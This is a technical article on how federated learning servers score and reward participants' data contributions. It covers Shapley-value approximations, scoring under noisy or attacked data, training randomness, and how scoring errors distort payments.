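A's data have not changed, but A's value has risen by 16 because A now gets credit for improving B's model. B's value is still positive, although the shared model would be better without B. Both values are correct under the Shapley definition, which gives B credit for what it could achieve alone, even when it harms the group.

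How much corruption lowers accuracy also depends on the task. Tang and colleagues trained models with 100 participants on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. When 70 of them had 50 to 60 per cent of their labels flipped, accuracy under FedAvg fell from 62.5 to 48.2 per cent on CIFAR-10, but only from 89.3 to 85.7 per cent on Fashion-MNIST. A score based on the percentage of wrong labels would not reflect this difference.

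In another experiment, half the participants added random noise to their updates. On CIFAR-10, doubling the size of the noise raised the accuracy loss from 5.9 to 22.3 percentage points, nearly the fourfold increase expected if the loss grows with the square of the noise. On Fashion-MNIST, the loss rose only from 4.3 to 9.9 points, so the squared relationship is a rough guide at best.

### An experiment with graded label noise

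The graded-noise experiment by Pejo and colleagues, mentioned earlier, is the most direct test of whether scores follow data quality. Five participants trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10. Even the participant with entirely random labels had about a tenth of them right, because the dataset has ten classes. GTG-Shapley measured utility by the model's loss. The scores again add up to 1 and come from ten runs.

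| Random labels | Cosine-based, FedAvg | GTG-Shapley, FedAvg | Cosine-based, Krum | GTG-Shapley, Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | .215 ± .001 | .203 ± .031 | .188 ± .003 | .194 ± .047 |
| 25% | .213 ± .000 | .193 ± .049 | .190 ± .003 | .195 ± .031 |
| 50% | .206 ± .000 | .197 ± .057 | .192 ± .004 | .201 ± .033 |
| 75% | .193 ± .000 | .218 ± .030 | .219 ± .006 | .208 ± .030 |
| 100% | .173 ± .001 | .189 ± .025 | .212 ± .013 | .203 ± .025 |

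Under FedAvg, GTG-Shapley gave the participant with clean labels a score of .203 and the one with wholly random labels .189. The highest score, .218, went to the participant with 75 per cent random labels. These differences are small relative to the spread between runs. If the spreads are standard deviations and the scores vary independently and normally, the participant with clean labels would outscore the one with wholly random labels in only about 64 per cent of runs, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

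Changing the aggregation rule didn't help. Pejo and colleagues also tried FedProx, which discourages participants from moving far from the shared model during local training, and FedNova, which corrects for differences in how much local training each participant does. With FedNova, the two cleanest participants had the highest GTG-Shapley scores, but the participant whose labels were all random came third. With FedProx and with Krum, the clean participant came last.

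One possible cause of these results is that GTG-Shapley starts each round from the shared model, which the cleaner participants keep improving, so one round of training on random labels undoes only part of that improvement. Using loss as the utility may also matter. Random labels push predictions towards equal probabilities, which can lower the test loss of an overconfident model, so a noisy participant might make a real contribution by that measure even if it adds nothing to accuracy. Here too, retrained Shapley values would help to tell measurement error from a real similarity in contributions. Whatever the cause, the experiment shows that GTG-Shapley, a widely used approximation, can fail to separate clean labels from random ones, even with just five participants.

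The cosine-based score fell steadily under FedAvg as the noise rose. It hardly varied between runs, but it also differed little between participants. If $10,000 were divided in proportion to the scores, the participant with clean data would receive $2,150 and the one with random labels $1,730.

Part of the compression comes from the formula. The method averages $1 - \cos(u_i, u_N)$ over the rounds to get a distance $\theta_i$, which it converts into the score

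$$\frac{1 - e^{-1/\theta_i}}{1 + e^{-1/\theta_i}}$$

An update that points in the same direction as the aggregate gets a score close to 1 before scaling, and one at right angles to it still gets 0.46. The plain cosines in the 2021 experiment by Xu and colleagues separated noisy participants from clean ones much more widely. The ranking of the scores may therefore be informative even when the gaps between them result from an arbitrary transformation.

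Krum reversed much of the order. The cosine-based score was highest for the participants with 75 and 100 per cent random labels and lowest for the clean one. An update can lie close to its neighbours even if it comes from noisy labels. When Krum selects a noisy update, it becomes the aggregate, so its sender matches the aggregate perfectly and everyone else is scored on their similarity to it. Pejo and colleagues suspect that Krum had trouble because four of the five participants had some random labels. Krum is designed to screen out a few bad updates from an honest majority.

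Zeno, another robust aggregation rule, keeps the updates that most reduce the loss on trusted test data, with a penalty for large updates. Under Zeno, the two noisiest participants still had the lowest cosine-based scores, .190 and .170. But the clean participant scored .211, slightly below the participants with 25 and 50 per cent random labels, who scored .217 and .212.

### Flipped labels and flipped updates

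Pejo and colleagues gave five participants similar, clean data and made one of them an attacker. When the attacker flipped its labels, the cosine-based score under FedAvg was .188 for the attacker and .203 for each honest participant. When it flipped its gradient instead, the scores were further apart, at .145 and .214. Flipping the gradient reverses the whole update, whereas training on flipped labels may still teach the model something about the images.

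GTG-Shapley separated the attackers from the honest participants less well. Under FedAvg, the label-flipping attacker scored .192 ± .041, slightly above one of the honest participants. The gradient-flipping attacker scored .184 ± .042, a little below the honest participants, but the difference was well within the spread.

Robust aggregation made the label-flipping attacker look slightly better:

| Aggregation rule | Attacker's cosine-based score | Attacker's GTG-Shapley score | Honest participants' GTG-Shapley scores |
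|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | .188 ± .001 | .192 ± .041 | .191 to .222 |
| Krum | .173 ± .001 | .198 ± .038 | .194 to .207 |
| Zeno | .172 ± .001 | .210 ± .039 | .186 to .209 |

Under Zeno, the attacker had the highest GTG-Shapley score. Pejo and colleagues attribute this to how GTG-Shapley tests coalitions. With FedAvg, a harmful update lowers the utility of any coalition its sender joins. A robust rule such as Zeno discards or dampens the update, so the coalition performs about as well with the attacker as without it, and the attacker's negative marginal contribution moves towards zero.

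The explanation is plausible, but the rise from .192 to .210 is less than half the spread between runs. Pejo and colleagues ran a statistical test and didn't detect a change in the attacker's GTG-Shapley scores when they replaced FedAvg with other aggregation rules. The evidence that the method failed to single out the attacker under any of the three rules is stronger than the evidence that robust aggregation raised the attacker's score.

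Consistent flipping may not lower a score based on correlation. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* examines correlated agreement, a method that pays participants when their reports match in ways that chance would not explain. With two classes, participants who all swap the labels have the same expected reward, 0.5, as participants who all report truthfully, because the swapped labels are just as predictable. In an experiment, a single participant that reversed the signs of its updates damaged the shared model and still received the full reward.

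### Rare data that look like bad data

Correct data can also produce unusual updates. In *Rewarding the Heroes*, Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) give the example of a hospital that contributes cases of a rare disease. Krum and similar rules assume that honest updates lie close together, so they treat the hospital's update as an attack. Cheng and colleagues call this the "Hero Penalty". Other researchers call participants with rare classes Mavericks. In *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning*, Ukaye, Tastan and colleagues (2026) share Liu and colleagues' worry that similarity scores undervalue these participants.

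A small calculation shows why direction alone cannot settle the matter. Suppose that four hospitals with common cases send the same update $c$, and a fifth, with rare cases, sends an update $r$ of the same length at right angles to it. The aggregate is $(4c + r)/5$, and the cosines are

$$\cos(c, u_N) = \frac{4}{\sqrt{17}} \approx 0.97, \qquad \cos(r, u_N) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{17}} \approx 0.24$$

If a hospital whose update is pure random noise replaced the rare-disease hospital, it would also score about 0.24, because in a model with millions of parameters a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to $c$. The server would pay both hospitals the same, although only the rare-disease hospital has useful information for the model.

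Krum affects the model as well as the score. The four matching updates are at distance zero from one another, so Krum never selects the fifth. The shared model therefore doesn't learn the rare disease, and removing the hospital doesn't change the model's accuracy. The hospital's measured contribution of zero is correct for the trained model, and the error is in the aggregation rule, which prevented the hospital from contributing.

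Similarity to the group is an even poorer guide when the majority is wrong. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues point out that the aggregate may contain malicious or low-quality updates, which makes it an unreliable standard. Averaging many updates tends to cancel independent random errors but not shared ones. If four of five hospitals use the same faulty labelling software, their updates agree, and the hospital with correct labels is the outlier.

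A test by Cheng and colleagues suggests how serious the confusion can be. They used CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, to test whether scores could pick out the participants with rare, valuable data. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen participant with such data above a randomly chosen participant without it. The best method not based on Shapley values reached 0.65, where guessing would give 0.5. Their own method reached 0.988, but it compares updates with trusted validation data that represent the whole task, so it can recognise a rare-disease hospital only if the validation data include the disease.

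### When the reference test set is faulty

Scores that don't rely on agreement usually need a reference test set, and most experiments give the server a good one. Tang and colleagues, for example, set aside a fifth of each benchmark's official test images for validation and left them clean. A real federation may have no such set. Ukaye and colleagues warn that validation data may be unavailable or biased relative to the participants' data.

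Random errors in the test labels are the mildest fault. Suppose that a share $\tau$ of the test labels are random draws from $C$ classes, independent of the models' predictions. A model with true accuracy $a$ has an expected measured accuracy of

$$a' = (1-\tau)\,a + \frac{\tau}{C}$$

The constant $\tau/C$ is the same for every model, so it cancels in any difference between two models. If the server also measures the starting model on this test set, every marginal contribution, and therefore every Shapley value, shrinks by the factor $1-\tau$. Rankings and proportional payments stay the same on average.

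Noisy test labels make contribution scores less certain. If there are ten classes and 20 per cent of the test labels are random, a model that is 80 per cent accurate appears 66 per cent accurate, and a one-point gap between two models shrinks to 0.8 points. With 1,000 test cases, the standard error of each accuracy also rises from about 1.3 to 1.5 points. The errors partly cancel when both models are tested on the same cases, but small contributions are still harder to distinguish from chance.

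Systematic errors in the test set can change how participants rank. Suppose the server takes its test scans from a hospital that wrongly labels borderline tumours as malignant, and these tumours make up a tenth of the test set. A participant that makes the same error would raise the model's measured accuracy, while one that labels the tumours correctly would lower it. The server would then give the higher reward to the participant with the wrong labels.

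Building a test set from the participants' data carries a similar risk. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues suggest that participants could each generate synthetic test data for the server to combine. A participant with mislabelled training data might reproduce the errors in its synthetic data, and those errors would then affect its score.

Noise in the test inputs has less predictable effects. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) added random noise to the features of validation examples but not to their labels, as an organisation might do to protect privacy. They valued individual training examples for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each new case according to the most similar training examples. As the noise increased, the Shapley values moved towards zero, their average and spread fell, and fewer of them were positive. This happened with both artificial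 data and real credit-card records.

The noise gives each validation example a different set of nearest neighbours. For examples near the boundary between two classes, positive and negative contributions increasingly cancel out, which narrows the range of values. For examples far from the boundary, the classifier usually makes the same prediction, but the credit moves to other training examples. In a test with two validation examples, both far from the boundary, the number of training examples with positive values fell by about 700. It fell by roughly 500 and 300 in the other two combinations of boundary and non-boundary examples.

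If all values shrank by the same factor, as they do with random label errors, proportional payments would not change. Here credit also moves between training examples, so payments can change. How much this matters for whole participants is unclear, because gains and losses may cancel across thousands of records. Shen and colleagues propose a correction that largely restores the original distribution of values, but it requires the spread of the values and the share that are positive, both computed on a clean validation set, which a server with only the noisy version doesn't have.

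A perfectly labelled test set can still be unrepresentative. If a share $\pi$ of the test cases are rare ones, additivity implies that a participant's Shapley value for accuracy is

$$\phi_i = (1-\pi)\,\phi_i^{\text{common}} + \pi\,\phi_i^{\text{rare}}$$

Suppose that a general hospital's data add 6 points of accuracy on common cases and 5 on rare ones, while a rare-disease specialist's data add 2 points on common cases and 40 on rare ones. If 1 per cent of the test cases are rare, the general hospital scores 6.0 and the specialist 2.4. If 20 per cent are rare, they score 5.8 and 9.6. The specialist ranks higher once rare cases exceed about 10 per cent of the test set. A server that draws test cases in proportion to how often they occur would therefore pay the specialist little, while one that gives each disease equal weight would pay it much more.

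The condition of the test inputs also affects the scores. In Pejo's experiments, accuracy scores were a poor guide to noise tolerance. A participant whose data help the model handle blurred photographs may therefore get little credit when the test photographs are clean, even if blurred ones are common where the model is used.

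## How large is the error when the data are clean?

Contribution scores contain errors even when every label is correct and every participant is honest. Training is random, the server usually has the resources to test only some coalitions, and it often recombines updates instead of retraining. In large federations, it also receives updates from only a few participants in each round. The choice of aggregation rule also changes the scores.

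### Random training

Two training runs on the same data rarely produce the same model, because the initial weights and the order of the training examples are random. The measured utility of a coalition is therefore

$$\hat v(S) = v(S) + e_S$$

where $v(S)$ is now the average over many runs and $e_S$ is the error from relying on one run. Suppose the errors for different coalitions are independent and have standard deviation $\sigma$. The leave-one-out score is a difference between two utilities, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or about $1.4\sigma$. With three participants, a Shapley value draws on seven trained models, three with a weight of ⅓ and four with a weight of ⅙ (ignoring signs). Its standard deviation is

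$$\sigma\sqrt{3 \cdot \tfrac{1}{9} + 4 \cdot \tfrac{1}{36}} = \tfrac{2}{3}\,\sigma$$

If accuracy varies by 1 point between runs, A's leave-one-out score of 10 in the earlier example varies by 1.4 points, and A's Shapley value of 35 varies by about 0.7. Noise of this size would rarely change who gets the larger reward in that group, but it would hide a contribution of a hundredth of a point.

*Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) showed that the error can be severe for individual training examples. It valued CIFAR-10 images in five runs that differed only in the random choices made during training, and plotted the results for 20 images, five of them mislabelled. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for the Shapley value, so the ranking from one run barely predicted the ranking in the next. The values of the mislabelled images overlapped heavily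 with those of the clean ones. Of the images that ranked in the top half, fewer than 10 per cent did so in every run, compared with about 6 per cent expected by chance.

The experiment scored single images, which affect accuracy far less than whole participants do. Suppose a model's accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs. A participant who adds 5 points stands out after one comparison. An image that adds 0.001 points would need about two million repetitions to bring the standard error of its leave-one-out score down to half its contribution. The experiment is strong evidence against ranking individual images from a few runs, but it doesn't show that hospitals' scores are equally random. Wang and Jia's remedy was to replace the Shapley value with the Banzhaf value.

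Later work has measured the noise more directly. *f-INE* (2025) treats the influence of a training example as a hypothesis to test against training randomness. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, retrained models on many random subsets of a dataset, several times per subset. They compared the variance between runs on the same subset with the variance between subsets. If $\lambda$ is the ratio of the two, and one averages $R$ runs per subset, a method whose predictions have a true correlation of $\rho$ with the models' expected outputs will appear to have a correlation of only

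$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}$$

The ratio differed widely between tasks. The last two columns give the correlation that a perfect method would appear to achieve.

| Task and model | $\lambda$ | One run | Average of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| QNLI question answering, BERT | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| WikiText-2 encyclopedia text, GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

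Randomness in training is therefore a much bigger problem in some settings than in others, and CIFAR-10, which many contribution experiments use, is a noisy setting. The ratios for participants are probably lower, because Vary and colleagues looked at outputs for individual test examples and at subsets of equal size, whereas a server averages over a whole test set and compares coalitions that can hold very different amounts of data.

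The best participant-level evidence is the spread of the GTG-Shapley scores in the clean CIFAR-10 experiment by Pejo and colleagues. On a payout of $10,000, payments of about $2,000 would vary by $190 to $300 from run to run. Part of this variation comes from GTG-Shapley's random choice of joining orders rather than from training.

One can also remove the variation by changing what the score measures. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) values each example's contribution to one specific run and includes that run's random choices in the utility function. Recomputing the scores for that run gives the same answer, but training again would change them, so the reward still depends partly on luck. A federation that trains only one model may still find it reasonable to pay for what happened in that run.

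### Testing only some coalitions

Sampling causes errors even if every utility is exact. In the three-participant example, A adds 50, 10 or 80 points depending on the joining order. The average over the six orders is 35 and the standard deviation is 26.9. A server that averages over $m$ randomly drawn orders gets a standard error of

$$\frac{26.9}{\sqrt{m}}$$

or 8.5 points for 10 orders and 2.7 for 100. Three participants have only six orders, so nobody would need to sample them, but twenty participants have more than two quintillion. Each order hands out exactly 100 points, which means that any excess credit for A comes out of the others' scores.

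Wei, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Data Valuation Approximation in Federated Learning*, compared several approximations with exact Shapley values from full retraining. They measured the relative error

$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat\phi_i - \phi_i)^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_i \phi_i^2}}$$

where $\hat\phi_i$ is the approximate value. The table shows their results for ten participants and a simple neural network. FEMNIST contains handwriting divided by writer, and Adult contains census-style records divided by occupation. The sampling methods had a budget of 32 sampling rounds, while the exact calculation covers all 1,024 coalitions and took almost 27 hours on FEMNIST.

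| Method | How it saves work | Error on FEMNIST | Error on Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated Monte Carlo | Samples joining orders | 0.82 | 2.19 |
| Group testing | Infers values from random coalitions | 0.85 | 1.97 |
| CC-Shapley | Compares sampled coalitions with everyone outside them | 1.16 | 0.09 |
| IPSS | Concentrates on small coalitions | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| $\lambda$-MR | Recombines updates in every round | 0.83 | 3.83 |
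| GTG-Shapley | Recombines updates and samples orders | 0.85 | 3.95 |

Giving every participant a score of zero would produce an error of 1. Most of the methods did only slightly better than that on FEMNIST, and several did much worse on Adult. The rewards may be less wrong than the scores, though. If a method doubled every participant's score, the error would also be 1, but proportional payments wouldn't change.

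Wei and colleagues' IPSS was the most accurate. It tests every coalition up to a certain size, then uses its remaining evaluations on coalitions one participant larger. For ten participants, it tests the empty coalition, all ten single participants and 21 of the 45 pairs. The method works when another participant adds little to a coalition that already has plenty of data.

That isn't always the case. In the three-participant example, C adds 10 points alone but 40 to a coalition of A and B. If the server tests only single participants and pairs, and leaves out the contributions to the full group, the Shapley values of 35, 35 and 30 become

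$$\phi_A = \phi_B = \frac{50 + 45}{3} \approx 31.7, \qquad \phi_C = \frac{10 + 40}{3} \approx 16.7$$

C's share of the credit drops from 30 to 21 per cent. The shortcut penalises participants whose data complement everyone else's.

A small relative error can also hide the differences that rewards should reflect. If half the participants were worth 0.088 and half 0.092, a score of 0.09 for everyone would have a relative error of about 0.02.

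### Recombining updates

The methods in the last two rows of the table, $\lambda$-MR and GTG-Shapley, recombine updates instead of retraining. Their errors are nearly the same, although only GTG-Shapley samples joining orders. Most of GTG-Shapley's error here therefore seems to come from recombination rather than sampling.

Recombined models start each round from the group's shared model rather than from scratch. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues found that this hardly changed the ranking of participants, but Wei and colleagues' results suggest that it can change the size of their scores considerably. It would help to know how large the errors remain after rescaling every set of scores to the same total, because dividing a fixed payment depends on relative scores.

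### Identical participants with different scores

When a federation has many participants, the server often uses only a few of them per round to reduce communication. The federated Shapley value, a 2020 method, computes a Shapley value among the selected participants in each round, gives everyone else zero for that round and adds up the results. Two participants with identical data have the same expected score, but the federation trains only once, so one may score higher by chance.

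In *Improving Fairness for Data Valuation in Horizontal Federated Learning*, Fan, Fang and colleagues (2021) gave two of ten participants identical sets of MNIST digits. They selected three participants at random in each of ten rounds and repeated the experiment 50 times. In about 65 per cent of the runs, the scores of the two participants with identical data differed by more than half of the larger score. If payment were proportional to score, one of them would then earn more than twice as much as the other for the same data.

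With $N$ participants, $m$ of them selected per round, the probability that the server selects one of the pair but not the other is

$$2p = \frac{2m(N-m)}{N(N-1)}$$

For ten participants and three selections, this is 42/90, or about 47 per cent. Suppose every selection earned the same credit. A participant could expect to be selected three times in ten rounds, but would have a 2.8 per cent chance of never being selected and earning nothing. The two scores would differ by more than half of the larger score in about 30 per cent of runs, and by exactly half in another 17 per cent.

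The measured figure of 65 per cent is higher, probably because selections aren't equally valuable. *A Survey of Federated Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2023) notes that data used early in training affect the model more than data used near the end. A participant selected in rounds 1 and 2 can therefore earn far more than one selected in rounds 9 and 10.

More rounds help if the credit is spread evenly over them. Relative to the average score, the standard deviation of the gap would be

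$$\frac{N}{m}\sqrt{\frac{2p}{T}}$$

for $T$ rounds, which is 72 per cent after ten rounds and 23 per cent after a hundred. If most of the improvement happens in the first few rounds, the luck of the early draws persists however long training continues.

Fan and colleagues' solution, the *completed federated Shapley value*, estimates what the unselected participants would have contributed. It arranges the utilities in a matrix with one row per round and one column per coalition. With ten participants each row has 1,024 entries, but three selected participants form only eight coalitions (including the empty one), so nearly all of the matrix is missing. The method approximates each entry as a product of two short lists of numbers, one for the round and one for the coalition:

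$$U_t(S) \approx w_t^{\top} h_S$$

It chooses the lists that best fit the observed entries, then uses them to fill in the rest. Recommender systems predict missing film ratings the same way. The approach is plausible here because a coalition's utility tends to change gradually between rounds and participants with similar data produce similar utilities. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, a few patterns accounted for most of the matrix.

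If the absolute errors in each column of the completed matrix add up to at most $\delta$, the scores of two identical participants differ by at most $4\delta/N$. In tests on four datasets, identical participants usually received closer scores from the completed matrix than from the original method. However, the server must include everyone in at least one round, and scoring takes roughly three times as long with 30 per cent participation. The server also can't check $\delta$ in a real federation, because that would require the missing utilities.

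Partial participation matters less in cross-silo learning, where a handful of organisations can take part in every round.

### Changing the aggregation rule

The aggregation rule determines how much a participant's update changes the model. If three participants send updates of 1, 2 and 9 to a model with a single parameter, the average is 4 and the median is 2.

| Participant removed | Change in the average | Change in the median |
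|---|---|---|
| The one who sent 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| The one who sent 2 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| The one who sent 9 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The participant who sent 9 has the most influence on the average and the least on the median. The rule also affects the shared model, so participants start the next round from a different point and send different updates.

Geimer, Fiz and State (2024), in *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning*, which they revised in 2025, carried out the largest study of this effect. They compared eight rules:

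- FedAvg, the usual weighted average
- FedAvgM, which adds momentum from earlier rounds
- FedAdagrad, FedAdam and FedYogi, which adapt the size of the server's steps
- FedMedian and FedTrimAvg, which limit the influence of extreme updates
- Krum, which keeps a single update

The experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three participants, and MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with five. They covered three levels of inequality between the participants' datasets, three amounts of local training and 70 random seeds, for more than 20,000 training runs in total. All participants were honest, and their datasets differed in size but had similar mixes of classes.

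Geimer and colleagues computed Shapley values from recombined updates in every round, gave earlier rounds more weight, and scaled the totals to percentages. They treated each participant's share of the data as its true contribution. The table gives the average error for the worst-measured participant under FedAvg with two passes over the local data per round. A higher $\alpha$ means more equal datasets.

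| Dataset | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 10$ | $\alpha = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.6 points | 6.1 points | 6.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.3 points | 5.9 points | 6.9 points |
| MNIST | 12.6 points | 7.7 points | 7.5 points |
| Fashion-MNIST | 13.1 points | 7.1 points | 5.7 points |

An error of 6 points on a payout of $10,000 is $600. Across all the rules and settings, the average worst error ranged from 4.7 points to 51.0, the highest being for Krum on CIFAR-100 with very unequal datasets. Apart from Krum, which did poorly, no rule was consistently better or worse than the others. FedYogi came first most often, but in only eight of 36 settings.

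In the most extreme cases, switching rules moved a participant's share by as much as 50 per cent of the total reward, or about 30 per cent when one of the rules was FedAvg. *FedRandom* (Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State, 2026), a follow-up that treats the scores from different rules as noisy samples of one contribution, reports standard deviations between rules of around 5 to 7 points on CIFAR-10.

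The rule may cause only part of the shift. Each rule needs its own training run, and some of the difference would appear even between two runs of the same rule. The round weights also varied, because Geimer and colleagues chose a separate cut-off round for each rule. A fairer test would keep the weights fixed and compare the shifts between rules with the shifts between repeated runs of one rule.

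Pejo and colleagues found much smaller changes when they averaged GTG-Shapley scores over ten runs. On their most unequal split of CIFAR-10, replacing FedAvg with FedProx or FedNova changed no participant's average score by more than 2.8 points. The results are compatible, since averaging hides large shifts in single runs and the rules were different. But a federation normally trains once, so its members are exposed to the variation between single runs.

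### When equal pay is more accurate

Geimer and colleagues also worked out how accurate it would be to ignore the scores and pay everyone the same. They drew the data shares $X_1, \dots, X_n$ from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to divide a whole into random parts. Each share averages $1/n$ and has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(X_i) = \frac{n-1}{n^2(n\alpha + 1)}$$

Equal pay gives everyone exactly $1/n$, so its expected squared error is the sum of the $n$ variances:

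$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^n \left(X_i - \tfrac{1}{n}\right)^2 = n \cdot \frac{n-1}{n^2(n\alpha+1)} = \frac{n-1}{n^2\alpha + n}$$

For three participants, this is 2/93 (about 0.0215) when $\alpha = 10$ and 2/903 (about 0.0022) when $\alpha = 100$. The next table compares equal pay with the scores on CIFAR-10, again with two local passes. Its second column is the standard deviation of a participant's share of the data around one third.

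| $\alpha$ | Spread of data shares | Equal pay | FedAvg | Best of the eight rules | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.6 points | 0.1667 | 0.0371 | 0.0240 | 0.2271 |
| 10 | 8.5 points | 0.0215 | 0.0086 | 0.0079 | 0.0714 |
| 100 | 2.7 points | 0.0022 | 0.0077 | 0.0077 | 0.0230 |

With very unequal datasets, the scores were far better than equal pay, except under Krum. At $\alpha = 10$ the results were mixed. Equal pay beat the FedAvg scores on MNIST with five or ten local passes, and it beat the Krum scores in every case. At $\alpha = 100$ equal pay beat the scores under all eight rules, on all four datasets and with every amount of local training. Even the best score on each dataset had two to four times the squared error of equal pay.

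FedAvg's error on CIFAR-10 hardly changes between $\alpha = 10$ and $\alpha = 100$, so one can estimate where equal pay overtakes it. Its squared error of about 0.008 equals that of equal pay when the three shares have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{0.008/3} \approx 0.05$$

Once the shares typically lie within about 5 percentage points of one third, the measurement error exceeds the differences the server is trying to measure. Equal pay is also better for the worst-off participant. At $\alpha = 100$, its average worst error is 3.3 points under a normal approximation, compared with 6.0 for FedAvg.

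These comparisons treat dataset size as the true measure of contribution. That is debatable when datasets are very unequal, because a participant with 5 per cent of the data might deserve more than 5 per cent of the credit if extra data bring diminishing returns. Some of the "error" at $\alpha = 1$ may therefore come from defining contribution differently. At $\alpha = 100$ the participants hold similar amounts of similar data, so almost any reasonable definition would give them nearly equal credit, and the errors are mostly in measurement. If anything, these errors are understated, because Geimer and colleagues set the cut-off rounds using the same data shares that they later treated as the true contributions.

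In practice, federations tend to choose members of similar size, the case in which the scores did worst compared with equal pay. Such a federation would need other reasons to score its members, such as suspicion that some hold poor data or contribute nothing.

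## How does an error in a score become an error in a reward?

The harm an inaccurate score does depends on the reward rule. The same scoring errors can send more than half the money to the wrong participant under one rule and less than a tenth under another.

### Sharing a fixed pot

Suppose the participants share a pot of money $P$ in proportion to their scores. Let $\phi_i$ be participant $i$'s true contribution, $T$ the sum of all true contributions and $w_i = \phi_i/T$ the participant's fair share. The server's score is $\phi_i + e_i$, and the errors of all participants add up to $E$. The error in participant $i$'s pay is then

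$$P\,\frac{\phi_i + e_i}{T + E} - P\,\frac{\phi_i}{T} = \frac{P}{T+E}\,(e_i - w_i E)$$

When the errors are small relative to the total, $T+E$ is close to $T$, which gives the first-order approximation

$$\text{error in pay} \approx \frac{P}{T}\,(e_i - w_i E)$$

The first term in the brackets is the participant's own error. The second is there because errors also change the total by which the server divides. Here is an example with a pot of $220:

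| | Participant 1 | Participant 2 | Participant 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True contribution | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Score | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Fair pay | $100 | $100 | $20 | $220 |
| Actual pay | $119 | $64 | $37 | $220 |
| Error in pay | +$19 | −$36 | +$17 | $0 |
| First-order approximation | +$21 | −$39 | +$18 | $0 |

Participants 1 and 2 deserve equal pay, but participant 1 receives almost twice as much. Participant 2's score is 30 per cent too low, but its pay is 36 per cent too low because the overestimates for the other two participants increase the total score.

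An error in one participant's score therefore changes everyone's pay. If only participant 3's score were wrong, participants 1 and 2 would each receive about $92, which is $8 less than they should, even though the server had scored them correctly.

Nobody's pay changes if every score is 20 per cent too high, because the errors cancel. But if every score is too high by the same amount, pay becomes more equal. In the example, adding 0.03 to each true contribution would lead to payments of about $92, $92 and $35.

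Random errors are hardest on small contributors. If the errors of $n$ participants are independent and have standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard deviation of participant $i$'s pay is roughly

$$\frac{P}{T}\,\sigma\sqrt{(1-w_i)^2 + (n-1)\,w_i^2}$$

With $\sigma = 0.01$, that is $8.40 for participants 1 and 2 and $9.20 for participant 3. These amounts are similar, but they are 8 per cent of fair pay for the first two and 46 per cent for the third. The error in pay also scales with $P/T$, so if the same pot rewarded contributions a tenth as large, the same error in a score would produce ten times the error in pay.

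A fixed price per point of score avoids the spillover, because each payment depends only on the participant's own score. At $1,000 per point, the three participants would receive $130, $70 and $40. The total would be $240, so somebody would have to supply another $20.

### Other reward rules

The next table applies several rules to the same three participants. The last column adds up what participants receive beyond their fair pay of $100, $100 and $20.

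| Rule | Pay with true contributions | Pay with the server's scores | Total overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | $100, $100, $20 | $119, $64, $37 | $36 |
| Equal pay | $73, $73, $73 | $73, $73, $73 | $53 |
| Equal shares for scores above 0.05 | $110, $110, $0 | $110, $110, $0 | $20 |
| Equal shares for scores above 0.08 | $110, $110, $0 | $220, $0, $0 | $120 |
| Rank prizes of $120, $80 and $20 | $100, $100, $20 | $120, $80, $20 | $20 |
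| Exponential | $100, $100, $20 | $150, $45, $25 | $55 |

Scoring errors don't affect equal pay, but equal pay doesn't reflect real differences in contribution. In this example, it overpays participant 3 by $53, more than the errors misdirect under proportional pay. If the errors were independent, equal pay would have a lower mean squared error relative to fair pay only if the errors' standard deviation exceeded about 0.043, twice participant 3's contribution. In the clean-data experiments of Geimer and colleagues, equal pay did better only because the participants' true shares were so similar.

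With a threshold, an error affects a participant's reward only if it moves their score across the cut-off, but then even a small error can change the reward substantially. With a cut-off of 0.05, all three participants remain on the correct side, so the errors have no effect. With a cut-off of 0.08, participant 2's error of 0.03 costs it $110. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03, a participant whose true contribution is 0.10 has a 5 per cent chance of falling below the lower cut-off and a 25 per cent chance of falling below the higher one. Thresholds are therefore safest in a wide gap between good and bad contributors, but a server that has only noisy scores may be unable to locate that gap.

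Rank prizes depend only on the order of the scores. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) compared them with pay by output. *Economic Contests* notes that crude measurements may be enough to tell contestants apart, and that contests can insure contestants against risks they all share. In federated learning, one such risk is a faulty test set that lowers every score by the same amount, which would distort proportional pay but leave rank prizes unchanged.

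Rank prizes work poorly when participants are nearly tied. Participants 1 and 2 contribute equally, so they should split the top two prizes. But even a tiny scoring error separates them, and one then receives $40 more than the other. Better measurement doesn't reduce this gap unless the server treats close scores as ties.

Concentrating the money on a few ranks makes the problem worse. Drugov and Ryvkin (2025), in *Robust Tournaments*, study how to set prizes when the organiser doesn't know how the noise is distributed. They look for the prizes that guarantee the most effort in the worst case, and find that every rank except the last should receive something. In a very large tournament, the prize for someone who outperforms a share $z$ of the field is

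$$-\log(1-z)$$

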